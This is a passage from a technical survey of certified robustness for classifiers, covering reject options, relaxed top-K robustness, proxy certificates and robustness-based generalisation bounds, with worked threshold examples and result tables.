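When a classifier is in use, there are no true labels, and the system has to decide what to do with each input as it arrives. One option is to return a prediction only if the certifier succeeds, which rejects unstable and undecided inputs alike. Leino and Fredrikson, in *Relaxing Local Robustness* (2021), use networks with this rule built in. If j is the top class and K_ji is a Lipschitz constant for the gap between the scores s_j and s_i, the network adds a "reject" class with the score

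max over i ≠ j of (s_i + r·K_ji).

This score is highest exactly when the Lipschitz certificate fails at radius r. Leino and Fredrikson compute the constants with power iteration, so the warning about that method's soundness applies here too.

In the threshold example at radius 0.05, the rule rejects inputs between 0.45 and 0.55. The error among accepted inputs is 0.03/0.90, or 3.3%, compared with 5% for all inputs. Rejection removes the mistakes near the decision boundary but none of the stable ones. It also lets an attacker make the system refuse to answer, for example by moving an input from 0.58 to 0.54, even though that move can't change the answer from 1 to 0.

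At a Euclidean radius of 0.141, the networks rejected 20.4% of test images from EuroSAT, a set of satellite photographs in ten land-use classes, and 64.0% of images from CIFAR-100. Some of these rejections seem unnecessary. Many EuroSAT images labelled "highway" also show fields or houses, so it may not matter if a small change to the image makes the classifier name the field instead of the road.

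Leino and Fredrikson therefore relax the definition of stability. Under relaxed top-K robustness, the network may return the set of its k highest-scoring classes, for any k up to K, as long as that set stays the same throughout the neighbourhood. The freedom to choose k matters because a stable top class doesn't imply a stable top two. With scores of 5, 3 and 2.9, changes of up to 0.5 in each score can't change the top class, but they can swap the second and third. A stricter version, affinity robustness, also requires all the classes in the set to belong to a group the designer has approved.

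| Data | What must stay the same | Certified, with the true class included | Rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EuroSAT | One class | 74.9% | 20.4% |
| EuroSAT | A set of up to three classes | 90.8% | 7.3% |
| EuroSAT | A set within an approved group | 81.9% | 15.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | One class | 28.1% | 64.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | A set of up to five classes | 36.0% | 56.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | A set within one of 20 superclasses | 32.3% | 59.9% |
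| TinyImageNet | One class | 21.0% | 63.9% |
| TinyImageNet | A set of up to five classes | 27.7% | 44.7% |

The approved groups in the third row let any class share a set with "highway" and "river", and let the two crop classes share a set. Part of the improvement comes from an easier test, since a set of three classes is more likely to contain the right one than a single class is. With two classes and K = 2, every input would pass and the guarantee would be meaningless. But about 80% of the certified inputs still had a guarantee for a single class. On CIFAR-100, the relaxed network gave a single-class guarantee to 5% of the images that the standard network had rejected, which suggests that the relaxed objective also helps training.

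### Certificates for wrong or attacked predictions

A system that returns only certified predictions can still return wrong ones. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that the word "certified" hides this from users. The certified radius is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest change of class, though papers often describe it as a lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, an input that someone has altered to cause a mistake. If the received input is itself an adversarial example, the certificate guarantees that nearby inputs get the same wrong class.

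An attacker who can change an input by more than the certified radius may be able to produce a wrong output that still has a valid certificate. In the threshold example, the classifier correctly assigns the clean input 0.48 to class 0. A change of 0.10 moves it to 0.58, where the output is 1 and a certificate at radius 0.05 is valid. An attacker limited to changes of 0.05 can reach at most 0.53, where the output is also 1 but no certificate at that radius exists.

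If the received input is within r of the clean one, the clean one is also within r of the received one, so a certificate at the received input proves that both have the same predicted class. When neighbourhoods aren't symmetric, the certificate has to cover the reverse changes. For example, to protect against inserted words, it must cover deletions from the received text.

Cullen and colleagues accept that the guarantee holds against an attacker who stays within the radius, but they worry that real attackers can go outside it and that users can't tell from a certificate whether one has. They add that certified radii can help attackers by showing them where not to search, and recommend revealing the radii only to people with trusted access to the model. In response to the argument that partial protection is better than none, they think users will probably mistake it for full security and neglect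 other measures.

Operators can measure how often certified predictions are wrong on inputs that nobody has attacked. Of the 7,500 certified predictions in the held-out sample of 10,000 inputs, 500 (6.7%) were wrong. Publishing this figure next to the number of certificates answers the part of the objection that concerns ordinary mistakes. Operators cannot use a held-out sample to estimate how often attackers will exceed the radius.

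### Proxy certificates

Randomised smoothing can take thousands of runs of the network to decide whether to accept one input. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, replace that decision with a cheap test, called a proxy certificate, that needs one run. In exchange, they allow a limited rate of false approvals. A false approval occurs when the test accepts a received input whose predicted class differs from that of the clean input. Their method, ProxC, works as follows:

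1. Run the expensive certificate at radius r on n unlabelled calibration inputs, which must come from the same distribution as future clean inputs and must not be training data.
2. Add noise with standard deviation σ to each calibration input once, and record the network's score for the predicted class.
3. Choose the lowest threshold at which (1 + the number of uncertified inputs with scores above it)/(n + 1) is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) − r/σ).
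4. In use, add noise to the received input once and approve the prediction if its score exceeds the threshold.

Only uncertified inputs count in step 3 because no change within r can flip a certified one. The calibration therefore cautiously treats undecided inputs as unstable. The limit in step 3 is lower than α because an attacker can also try to raise the chance of approval. By the argument behind randomised smoothing, a change of size r can raise an approval probability p to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ). With α = 5%, σ = 0.5 and r = 0.12, the limit on clean inputs is 2.97%, since an attacker can raise a probability of 2.97% to at most 5%. With 500 calibration inputs, at most 13 uncertified inputs may pass the threshold.

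The table compares the two methods on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 network, σ = 0.5 and α = 5%.

| Radius | Smoothing: approved | Smoothing: approved and right | ProxC: approved | ProxC: approved and right | ProxC: false approvals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.14 | 70.06% | 56.08% | 56.11% | 48.53% | 2.29% |
| 0.25 | 64.91% | 53.61% | 46.29% | 41.70% | 1.25% |
| 0.50 | 54.65% | 47.62% | 29.01% | 28.04% | 0.26% |

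At radius 0.75, smoothing still certified 45.54% of images, while ProxC approved none. At the radii where ProxC works, it needs far fewer runs than smoothing, 51 per image instead of 2,000. Of those 51 runs, 50 are for the majority vote that determines the class. ProxC can also serve as a filter, with smoothing run only on the inputs it rejects. At radius 0.14, this combination approved 72.35% of images with an average of 829 runs. It approved slightly more images than smoothing alone because the total includes some false approvals. At radius 0.50, ProxC rejects three quarters of the images, so the combination is only 1.3 times as fast as smoothing alone.

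For comparison, Zargarbashi and colleagues quote a certified accuracy of 41.2% for the largest LipNeXt network at a radius of about 0.14. That network needs only one run, and its guarantee holds for each input separately, whereas ProxC's holds only on average.

The average includes inputs that the proxy rejects, so the share of approvals that are false can be much higher than α. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.12, false approvals made up 2.80% of all images but 5.95% of approved ones. Among approved images of cats and deer, the share was about 12%. Most false approvals had scores just above the threshold, and only 0.1% of the highest-scoring tenth of images were false approvals.

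The guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration sets. Across 500 random sets of 500 images, the false-approval rate on clean images averaged 2.80%, with a standard deviation of 0.76 percentage points, so some sets exceeded the 2.97% limit. Larger calibration sets reduce this variation and are essential at larger radii. At radius 0.50, the limit in step 3 is only 0.41%, so the proxy can't approve anything with fewer than 244 calibration inputs. Setting a separate threshold for each class would protect the cats and deer better, but each class would need its own calibration set.

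## Bounding expected loss by counting unstable training samples

One can bound the error rate by counting wrong predictions on held-out labelled data. If all the labelled data was used for training, counting errors on it usually underestimates the error rate. Xu and Mannor offer a way to use the training set anyway. If the loss hardly changes in the region around each training example, the training loss is a good estimate of the expected loss. The remaining error depends on how well the sample represents the different regions.

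### Cells and the loss within them

Let Z be the data space, whose points z = (x, y) are inputs together with their labels. Before the sample is drawn, divide Z into K disjoint cells C₁, …, C_K. A learning algorithm A is (K, ε(S))-robust if, for every example s in the training set S and every point z in the same cell as s,

|ℓ(A_S, s) − ℓ(A_S, z)| ≤ ε(S).

Here A_S is the classifier trained on S. If losses lie between 0 and M, and the n training examples are independent draws from the data distribution, then with probability at least 1 − δ

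|expected loss − training loss| ≤ ε(S) + M·√((2K ln 2 + 2 ln(1/δ)) / n).

The first term on the right, the robustness term, measures how much the loss varies within cells. The second, the uncertainty term, accounts for the sample being finite.

A simple example is a classifier that divides the inputs into regions and gives each region the most common label among the training examples in it. Its prediction never changes within a region, so ε(S) = 0 and only the uncertainty term remains.

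The proof has four steps:

1. Write the expected loss as the sum of μ(C_i)·L_i over all cells, where μ(C_i) is the probability of cell i and L_i is the average loss on new examples that fall in it.
2. Replace each μ(C_i) with N_i/n, the share of training examples in the cell. The sum is now an average over training examples, in which each example contributes the average loss of its cell. It differs from the training loss by at most ε(S).
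3. The replacement in step 2 changes the sum by at most M times the total error Σ|N_i/n − μ(C_i)|.
4. The total error is twice the largest amount by which the sample overstates the probability of any union of cells. There are 2^K unions, and Hoeffding's inequality covers each one. The total error is therefore at least λ with probability at most 2^K·exp(−nλ²/2). Setting this equal to δ gives the uncertainty term.

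Only step 4 uses probability, and that step doesn't involve the classifier. The bound therefore holds for any network size and training method.

However, the cells can't depend on the training set. If someone drew a tiny cell around each training example and put everything else in one large cell, the loss would barely vary within the tiny cells, so ε(S) would be close to zero. But the whole sample would fall in cells whose true probability is almost zero, so the total error would be close to 2, its maximum. Xu and Mannor leave open whether a useful bound exists for cells that adapt to the sample.

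Step 3 is looser than necessary. If the sample frequencies are too high for some cells, they must be too low for others by the same total. In *Concentration Inequalities for Multinoulli Random Variables*, Qian, Fruit and colleagues (2020) use this to show that the change is at most M/2 times the total error, so the uncertainty term can be halved.

### Why cells fix the label

Suppose the cells in the threshold example divided only the inputs, and one cell ran from 0.90 to 0.95. The classifier outputs 1 throughout this cell, but the true label is 0 below 0.93 and 1 above it. The loss is therefore 1 below 0.93 and 0 above it, so ε(S) = 1 even though the prediction never changes within the cell.

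Xu and Mannor avoid this by giving each cell a single label as well as an input region. The region from 0.90 to 0.95 becomes two cells, one for label 0, where the loss is 1 everywhere, and one for label 1, where it is 0 everywhere. In general, if the prediction is constant over a region, the loss is constant in each of that region's cells. However, this multiplies K by the number of classes.

Fixing the label also removes the need for truth proximity, the assumption that the true label is constant within each neighbourhood. If a region contains both labels, their proportions in the sample approximate their true proportions there. Stable but wrong predictions don't add to the robustness term, because the training loss already includes them. Swapping every label no longer invalidates the bound, because the training loss rises along with the expected loss.

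### Only the unstable samples count

With 0-1 loss, ε(S) is either 0 or 1. If the prediction changes anywhere in the cell of even one training example, ε(S) is 1 and the bound is vacuous. Than, Phan and Vu (2024), in *Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization*, object to using the worst cell and instead give each cell its own robustness term.

Xu and Mannor's own remedy is pseudo-robustness, which requires the condition on the loss for only n̂ of the n training examples. The proof is the same except in step 2, where each of the other n − n̂ examples can differ from the average loss of its cell by up to M. The bound becomes

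|expected loss − training loss| ≤ (n̂/n)·ε(S) + M·((n − n̂)/n + √((2K ln 2 + 2 ln(1/δ)) / n)).

For classifiers, let n̂ be the number of training inputs that are more than γ from the decision boundary. Cover the input space with balls of radius γ/2, and turn them into disjoint regions by assigning each point to the first ball that contains it. Any two points in a region are then at most γ apart. If a training input is stable at radius γ, the prediction is constant over its whole region, and the loss is constant in its cell. So ε(S) = 0 for these n̂ examples, and with 0-1 loss

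|expected loss − training loss| ≤ (n − n̂)/n + √((2K ln 2 + 2 ln(1/δ)) / n).

The first term is the unstable fraction of the training sample. For two classes, K is twice the covering number, which is the smallest number of balls of radius γ/2 that cover the input space.

To evaluate the bound, one can run a certifier on the training inputs and set n̂ to the number it certifies. Undecided inputs then count as unstable.

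In the threshold example with n = 10,000, γ = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, twenty intervals of width 0.05 cover the inputs, so two labels give K = 40. About 1,000 training inputs are unstable, a fraction of 0.10. The uncertainty term is √((55.5 + 9.2)/10,000) = 0.08, so the generalisation gap is at most 0.10 + 0.08 = 0.18. With a training loss of 0.05, the error rate is at most 0.23 with 99% confidence. The true error rate is 0.05.

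Two small changes tighten this bound. Halving the uncertainty term lowers it by 0.04. The bound also double-counts the roughly 200 inputs that are both unstable and misclassified, once in the training loss and once in the unstable fraction. Counting them once replaces 0.05 + 0.10 with 0.13, which is the robust risk in the sample. The error rate is then at most 0.13 + 0.04 = 0.17. With 500 errors in a held-out sample of the same size, the bound would be 0.065, so the cell argument is worth using only when there are no held-out data.

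Pseudo-robustness also helps when the inputs are unbounded, so no finite number of small cells can cover them. *Theoretical guarantees for neural estimators in parametric statistics* (2025) studies networks that estimate the parameters of a statistical model from simulated data, which can take arbitrarily large values. The proof divides only a bounded region into small cells and counts the training inputs outside it as exceptions. This works because the loss is bounded and few inputs fall outside the region.

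### Choosing the radius

A smaller radius leaves fewer inputs unstable but requires more cells. For the threshold example with n = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, Xu and Mannor's formula gives these values:

| Radius γ | Cells K | Unstable fraction | Uncertainty term | Bound on the gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 20 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| 0.05 | 40 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| 0.025 | 80 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
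| 0.01 | 200 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.19 |

Choosing K, the number of cells, to get the smallest bound after seeing the results requires a correction. Xu and Mannor replace ln(1/δ) with ln(K(K+1)/δ), which makes the bound valid for every K at once, provided that the partition for each K was fixed in advance. At radius 0.025, this raises the bound only from 0.16 to 0.17.

### Too many cells for images

With d input dimensions, two classes and cubes of side 0.05, the number of cells K is 2 × 20^d. For n = 10,000, the uncertainty term is 0.08 in one dimension, 0.33 in two and 1.49 in three. It is below 1 only when K is less than about 0.72n, so the method needs more training examples than cells.

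Images are far beyond this limit. Certifying CIFAR-10 images at the usual ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 requires cubes with sides of that length. Dividing the range of each of the 3,072 input values into 32 intervals gives about 10^4,624 cubes for each class. The training set has only 50,000 images, so the bound would be vacuous even if all of them were stable at that radius.

A better inequality for the total error can't remove this problem in general. Qian and colleagues show that for K equally likely cells and a large sample, the total error itself grows like √K. With 40 such cells and 10,000 examples, it averages about 0.05, not far below the 0.08 that the bound allows at 99% confidence. This result contradicted a 2017 claim by Agrawal and Jia that they had removed the dependence on K, and they later accepted the correction.

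### Counting only the occupied cells

Since real data occupy only a small part of the input space, most cells contain no training examples. Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds*, exploit this. If T is the number of cells that contain at least one training example, their bound for 0-1 loss replaces the uncertainty term with at most

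(√2 + 1)·√(T ln(2K/δ) / n) + 2T ln(2K/δ) / n.

K now appears only inside a logarithm. The main difficulty in the proof is the empty cells, because adding up a separate error for each one would bring √K back. Kawaguchi and colleagues use the fact that all the probabilities sum to 1. The empty cells can hold a lot of probability only if the occupied cells hold much less than their share of the sample, so it is enough to bound the errors of the T occupied cells. The logarithm appears because the occupied cells aren't known in advance, so the inequality for a single cell has to hold for all K cells at once.

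They also show that T can stay small as the sample grows. If the cell probabilities, sorted from largest to smallest, fall at least exponentially, T grows no faster than the logarithm of n, whatever K is. They acknowledge that T is unknown until the training data arrive, so the bound can't be computed beforehand.

In the threshold example, 22 of the 40 cells are occupied, because only the regions starting at 0.50 and 0.90 contain both labels. The new uncertainty term is 0.34 + 0.04 = 0.38, nearly five times the old one. With 22 occupied cells and 10,000 examples, the new term is smaller than the old one only when K is above about 1,500.

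When K is huge, the logarithm can make the bound vacuous even if T is small. The new term is below 1 only if T ln(2K/δ) is less than about 0.106n. Kawaguchi and colleagues used cells of side 0.1, which gives 10^784 input regions for MNIST. With ten labels and δ = 0.01, the logarithm is about 1,813. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so the bound is vacuous if they occupy more than three cells, and they must occupy at least ten because they have ten different labels. For CIFAR-10, the term would exceed 1 even if all the training images were in the same cell.

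The experiments don't show this, because they compare T with K and never compute the whole bound. T was far smaller than K on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and three other image datasets. With the pixel grid, it had to be, because T can't exceed the number of training images.

Kawaguchi and colleagues also tried two ways of reducing K. One was to set aside most of the images as unlabelled data and form a cell from the inputs nearest to each of them. This is allowed because the cells may depend on any data except the labelled examples used in the bound. It left 5,000 labelled images for most of the datasets. MNIST would have 55,000 cells, and the new term would be below 1 only if the labelled images occupied fewer than about 30 of them. They report that T was smaller than K, which is a much weaker condition.

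The other way was to project the images at random onto a few dimensions. This gave 100 cells, of which fewer than 30 were occupied, for datasets of around 60,000 images. Both uncertainty terms are now well below 1. At δ = 0.01, the old term is 0.05 and the new one is 0.18 for 30 occupied cells. The new term is smaller than the old one only if at most two cells are occupied.

The projection also makes the robustness term worse. Each projected coordinate is a weighted average of all the pixel values, so a cell groups images by overall brightness, whatever they depict. A useful classifier will almost certainly assign different classes to images in the same cell. Every training example in that cell then counts as unstable, and the first term of the bound approaches 1. Kawaguchi and colleagues didn't compute the robustness term because it is the same in the old and new bounds. Their theorem improves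 on the old bound when there are many cells and few are occupied, but their experiments don't include a partition for which the complete bound is known to be informative.

### A bound built from certificates

*COMPLEX*, the September 2026 method for classifying data by topological features, shows how certificates can make the robustness term zero and still leave a useless bound. It turns each object into a list of 1,600 numbers, and one of its classifiers assigns each new object the class of the nearest training example.

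The paper's certificate guarantees, under certain conditions, that training examples of different classes are at least a distance ρ apart in this 1,600-dimensional space. Any new point less than ρ/2 from a training example then gets the same class as that example, by the argument Yang and colleagues use for separated classes.

If the partition's cells have diameter below ρ/2 and all points in a cell share a label, every point in a cell with a training example has the same loss as that example, so ε(S) = 0. The training loss is also zero, because each training example is its own nearest neighbour. The bound on the error rate therefore equals the uncertainty term.

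The uncertainty term is enormous because covering a 1,600-dimensional ball at the scale of ρ takes more than 10^6,000 cells with the paper's settings. The paper also explains why a more efficient covering wouldn't be enough. In its experiments, the median distance from a test object to the nearest training example was 6 to 12 times ρ, and the paper concludes that no two training examples share a cell. There must then be at least as many cells as examples, so the uncertainty term is at least √(2 ln 2) ≈ 1.18 however large the sample is.

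Counting only occupied cells doesn't help here, because the number of occupied cells, T, equals the number of training samples, n. Kawaguchi and colleagues' term therefore stays above 1 for any sample size. Their method requires many samples to fall in the same few cells, but the certificate holds only at distances too short for that to happen.

Even the best possible bound on the generalisation gap would be weak for the nearest-neighbour rule, which was 78% accurate on Orbit5k, a benchmark of point clouds. Its training error is zero, so the gap is about 0.22, and no valid bound can be lower. The paper's best results on the same benchmark, around 91% to 92%, come from a different classifier that the bound doesn't cover. The theorem also requires the method's reference points to cover the data closely enough, and none of the tested configurations met that condition.

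### Weak robustness and generalisation

Xu and Mannor also prove that a property they call weak robustness is equivalent to generalisation. An algorithm generalises, in their sense, if the expected loss exceeds the training loss by an amount that shrinks to zero or below as n grows. It is weakly robust if there are sets D_n of possible test samples of size n such that

- a fresh sample belongs to D_n with probability approaching 1, and
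- the highest average loss on any sample in D_n exceeds the training loss by an amount that shrinks to zero or below.

They conclude that robustness is a fundamental property that learning algorithms need in order to work. But weak robustness involves no cells, no distances and no requirement that similar inputs have similar losses. To prove that every algorithm that generalises is weakly robust, one can define D_n as the set of samples whose average loss is at most slightly above the training loss. By the law of large numbers, a fresh sample then falls in D_n with probability approaching 1. The theorem therefore comes close to restating the definition of generalisation.

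An algorithm can generalise and be weakly robust even if its predictions are unstable. For example, suppose an algorithm ignores its data and always returns a classifier whose output alternates between 0 and 1 on stripes a millionth of a unit wide. The training loss approaches the expected loss as the sample grows, so the algorithm generalises and is weakly robust. But every input is unstable at radius 0.05, and the bound based on counting unstable samples exceeds 1.

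The equivalence also gives no rate of convergence. An algorithm that memorises its training set when it has fewer than a billion examples, and returns a constant classifier otherwise, would satisfy both definitions. But with 10,000 examples, its training loss could be 0 while its error rate on new inputs was 1/2.

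## Bounding expected loss region by region

Xu and Mannor's basic bound has one robustness term for the whole data space. Region-wise bounds give each region its own term, weighted by the share of the training sample in that region. This can bring a bound on the error rate from above 1 to well below it, but the new terms involve quantities that can't be computed from the training set alone.

### Why a single robustness term fails

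With 0-1 loss, Xu and Mannor's single term ε(S) is 1 if any occupied cell contains both right and wrong predictions, even if that cell holds only one training example in a million. Than and colleagues show that this affects even the Bayes classifier, which has the lowest possible error, when the classes overlap. For example, suppose inputs are uniform on the unit interval and an input x has label 1 with probability x. The Bayes classifier predicts 1 when x is at least 0.50, and its error rate is 0.25. Consider the cell of points with label 0 and x between 0.475 and 0.525. The classifier is right about the points below 0.50 and wrong about the rest. Once a training example falls in this cell, ε(S) is 1 and the bound is at least about 1.25. More data would shrink the uncertainty term but leave ε(S) at 1. Smaller cells wouldn't help either, unless a cell edge lay exactly at 0.50.

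Overlap matters because it puts both labels on both sides of the decision boundary. If every input had only one possible label, the Bayes classifier would make no mistakes, so the loss would be 0 everywhere and ε(S) would also be 0.

The single term can also rank classifiers in the wrong order. In the same example, a classifier that always outputs 1 has an error rate of 0.50. Its prediction never changes, so the loss is constant in every cell and ε(S) = 0. Apart from the uncertainty term, its bound is 0.50, well below the Bayes classifier's 1.25.

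### Giving each cell its own term

As before, cell i has probability μ(C_i) and holds N_i of the n training examples, and L_i is the average loss on new examples from it. Write L̂_i for the average loss on its training examples. The generalisation gap then splits into two sums:

expected loss − training loss = Σ L_i·(μ(C_i) − N_i/n) + Σ (N_i/n)·(L_i − L̂_i).

An uncertainty term U, such as the one from Kawaguchi and colleagues, bounds the sum containing μ(C_i) − N_i/n. The other sum compares new examples with training examples from the same cell. Than and colleagues derive three bounds that differ in how they handle this comparison.

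The tightest bound uses the average loss. The sum of (N_i/n)·L̂_i is the training loss, so it cancels:

expected loss ≤ Σ (N_i/n)·L_i + U.

The next bound uses the average variation V_i. This is the average difference in loss, ignoring its sign, between a training example in the cell and a new one. L_i − L̂_i can't be larger than V_i, so

expected loss ≤ training loss + Σ (N_i/n)·V_i + U.

The loosest of the three replaces V_i with the worst-case variation W_i, the largest difference between any training example in the cell and any other point there:

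expected loss ≤ training loss + Σ (N_i/n)·W_i + U.

Replacing every W_i with the largest one gives the old bound, with its single ε(S).

With 0-1 loss, V_i is the probability that the classifier is right about one of the two examples and wrong about the other:

V_i = L̂_i·(1 − L_i) + L_i·(1 − L̂_i).

Adding L̂_i to this gives L_i + 2L̂_i·(1 − L_i). The average-variation bound is therefore higher than the average-loss bound by the weighted sum of 2L̂_i·(1 − L_i), and the two are equal for a classifier with no training errors.

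These bounds can be applied to the threshold example by dividing the inputs into regions of width 0.05, shifted so that one runs from 0.475 to 0.525. Each region forms two cells, one per label. Only the label 0 cell in that region, which covers inputs from 0.475 to 0.52, contains both right and wrong predictions. Its probability is 0.045, and the classifier is wrong from 0.50 to 0.52, which is 4/9 of the cell. The average variation there is 2 × 4/9 × 5/9 = 0.494, so the cell contributes 0.494 × 0.045 = 0.022 to the bound. The other cells contribute nothing because the prediction is constant within each of them.

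The table gives each bound without the uncertainty term, assuming the training sample matches the distribution exactly. The last column is for the Bayes classifier in the overlapping example, with the same regions.

| Bound | Threshold example | Bayes classifier, overlapping classes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single robustness term | 1.05 | 1.25 |
| Worst-case variation | 0.095 | 0.30 |
| Average variation | 0.072 | 0.275 |
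| Average loss | 0.050 | 0.25 |
| True error rate | 0.05 | 0.25 |

If the sample grows while the cells stay fixed, the average-loss bound approaches the true error rate. In both examples, the two variation bounds stay above that rate unless the cells also shrink.

Most of the drop from 1.05 to 0.095 was already possible with Xu and Mannor's pseudo-robustness. With 0-1 loss, W_i is 1 in a mixed cell and 0 elsewhere, so the worst-case bound adds the share of training examples in mixed cells. Pseudo-robustness adds the same amount if those examples are treated as the exceptions. Using averages is the more substantial change, because they add less for a cell where nearly all outcomes are the same.

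### Using certificates to fill in the unknown losses

The average-loss bound is the expected loss with each μ(C_i) replaced by N_i/n, plus U, so it looks almost circular. It still depends on the L_i, which are unknown and can't be computed from the training labels, because the classifier may do better on its training examples than on new ones from the same cell.

Certificates can settle some of these values. If a certificate proves that the prediction is constant over a region, the loss is constant in each of the region's cells, so L_i = L̂_i. For the other cells we can assume the worst, L_i = 1. The average-loss bound then becomes

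expected loss ≤ (share of training examples that are wrong and in certified regions) + (share in uncertified regions) + U.

In the threshold example, the regions are no wider than 0.05, so one stable training input at radius 0.05 certifies its whole region. The region from 0.525 to 0.575 contains unstable inputs, such as 0.53, but a certificate for 0.56 proves that the prediction is constant throughout. The region from 0.425 to 0.475 is similar. Only the region from 0.475 to 0.525 has no stable input, and it contains 5% of the training examples. Errors in certified regions, all between 0.90 and 0.93, make up another 3%. With 10,000 examples, 42 cells and 99% confidence, the halved version of Xu and Mannor's uncertainty term is about 0.04, so the error rate is at most 0.05 + 0.03 + 0.04 = 0.12. Counting each unstable input separately gave a bound of 0.17.

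This calculation needs no held-out data and gives a proven result. But each region has to be small enough for a certificate at one input to cover it. For images, there are again so many regions that the uncertainty term is useless.

### The ImageNet figures

Than and colleagues use much larger cells and estimate the unknown quantities from validation data. They tested 20 networks trained on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images, with 10,000 cells and δ = 0.01. These are the results for ResNet18, a convolutional network with 18 layers:

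| Bound | Computed value for ResNet18 |
| --- | --- |
| Single robustness term | 1.527 |
| Worst-case variation | 1.527 |
| Average variation | 0.917 |
| Average loss | 0.625 |

The network's measured error on the validation images is 0.302. The single-term and worst-case bounds are equal, so nearly every training image must have shared a cell with both right and wrong predictions, which is unsurprising with an average of 128 training images per cell. Weighting the cells therefore made no difference until Than and colleagues also replaced the worst case with an average.

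The values 0.917 and 0.625 are below 1, but they aren't proved bounds. ImageNet has 50,000 validation images, or about five for each of the 10,000 cells. Even if the classifier got all five right in a cell, the 99% upper limit on its error there would be 0.60, or 0.94 if the limits had to hold in all cells at once. The errors in these small-sample estimates may largely cancel when averaged over many cells, but the theorem requires the true values, and the stated confidence doesn't cover the error in estimating them. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker argue more generally that numerical approximations of critical quantities weaken the practical assurance a bound provides. Than and Phan, who developed the region-wise bounds with a third author, also acknowledge in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) that one can't compute these earlier bounds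 exactly from the training set.

The uncertainty term has a similar problem. Kawaguchi and colleagues' simpler version, which needs only the number of occupied cells, is about 1.04 if all 10,000 cells are occupied. That alone would make every bound in the table vacuous. To get below 1, one needs a refined version that takes account of how well the classifier does in each cell. Writing A for ln(2K/δ), Than and Phan give it as

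(√A/n)·Σ √N_i·(L₀ + √2·L_i) + (2A/n)·(T·L₀ + Σ L_i),

where the sums run over the T occupied cells and L₀ is the highest average loss in any empty cell. If the classifier is usually right, the L_i are small and so are their contributions. But the L_i are the same unknown values as before, and L₀ depends on cells for which there are no training examples at all. With 10,000 cells of roughly equal size, a single empty cell in which the classifier was always wrong would add about 0.56 to the bound compared with having no empty cells, however improbable that cell was.

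Anyone who has the validation images can use them to bound the error rate directly. For 50,000 images at 99% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of √(ln 100/100,000) = 0.007, so ResNet18's error rate is at most 0.302 + 0.007 = 0.309. This bound is less than half of 0.625 and requires no cells or estimated terms. It assumes that nobody used the validation images to choose the network, which is doubtful for such a popular benchmark, but estimates of L_i from the same images depend on the same assumption.

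### A bound from the training set alone

Than and Phan try to avoid needing validation labels. Their computable bound is the training error plus a term that depends on the sample size, the chosen confidence and the number of training images in each cell. Using 200 cells, they report bounds below 1 at 95% confidence for 30 networks with up to about 645 million parameters.

They formed the cells in three ways, each time assigning an image to the nearest of 200 centres. The centres were random points in the input space, random points in the feature space of a ResNet-18 network, or the centres of clusters of validation images. The table gives the results for four of the networks. For comparison, this report adds a classifier that memorises the training images and outputs one fixed class for anything else.

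| Network | Training error | Test error | Bound, random cells | Bound, ResNet-18 features | Bound, validation clusters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet50 V1 | 13.1% | 23.9% | 49.8% | 45.1% | 39.6% |
| ResNet152 V2 | 5.2% | 17.7% | 41.8% | 37.1% | 31.7% |
| VGG19 | 16.1% | 27.6% | 52.8% | 48.1% | 42.6% |
| ViT L 16 V1 | 3.5% | 20.3% | 40.1% | 35.4% | 30.0% |
| Memorising classifier | 0% | about 99.9% | 36.7% | 32.0% | 26.5% |

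The last row shows that the theorem is false as stated. The theorem requires only independent examples and a bounded loss, and it allows the classifier to depend on the training set in any way, so it covers the memorising classifier. That classifier has zero training error if no image appears twice with different labels. A new image almost never matches a stored one exactly, so the classifier almost always predicts the fixed class, which is right for only about one image in a thousand because ImageNet has 1,000 classes of similar size. Its error rate on new images is therefore almost certainly about 99.9%, while the theorem limits it to 26.5% with 95% confidence.

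The mistake is in the comparison between L_i and L̂_i. The proof treats the trained classifier as fixed and the training examples in each cell as fresh draws from that cell. This would be correct if the classifier had been chosen before the sample was drawn, but training fits the classifier to these examples. For the memorising classifier, L̂_i is 0 in every occupied cell while L_i is close to 1. Xu and Mannor's robustness term and the variation terms of Than and colleagues account for this difference, but the computable bound has no such term.

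The step would be valid if the classifier were chosen independently of the 1.28 million images. In that case, however, the cells would be unnecessary, because Hoeffding's inequality alone would give a margin of 0.0013 at 99% confidence.

The computed values are above the measured test error for all 30 networks. This is weak support for the method, because each partition adds the same amount (36.7, 32.0 or 26.5 percentage points) to every network's training error. For nine networks, the published values for two of the partitions seem to be in the wrong rows. The results therefore show only that no network's test error exceeds its training error by more than 26.5 points, which is already clear from the measured errors, where the largest gap is 16.9 points.

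Even without the error in the proof, the cells would need to be chosen carefully, because Than and Phan require the partition to be independent of the training set. Cells based on a ResNet-18 network meet this condition only if the network was trained on other data, but the standard pretrained version was trained on the ImageNet training set itself. Than and Phan's clusters of validation images don't have this problem.

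The number of cells also involves a trade-off: having very few increases one part of the added amount, because each cell holds a large share of the images, while having very many increases the uncertainty term. For 200 equally likely cells, the formula adds about 26 points, so the added amount for the validation clusters was already close to the smallest possible with 200 cells. If the number of cells stays fixed, the added amount doesn't shrink to zero, however large the sample. Than and Phan suggest letting the number of cells grow with the square root of the sample size n, which makes the added amount fall in proportion to n^(−1/4). At that rate, halving it takes 16 times as much data.

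### Counting stable and unstable samples in each region

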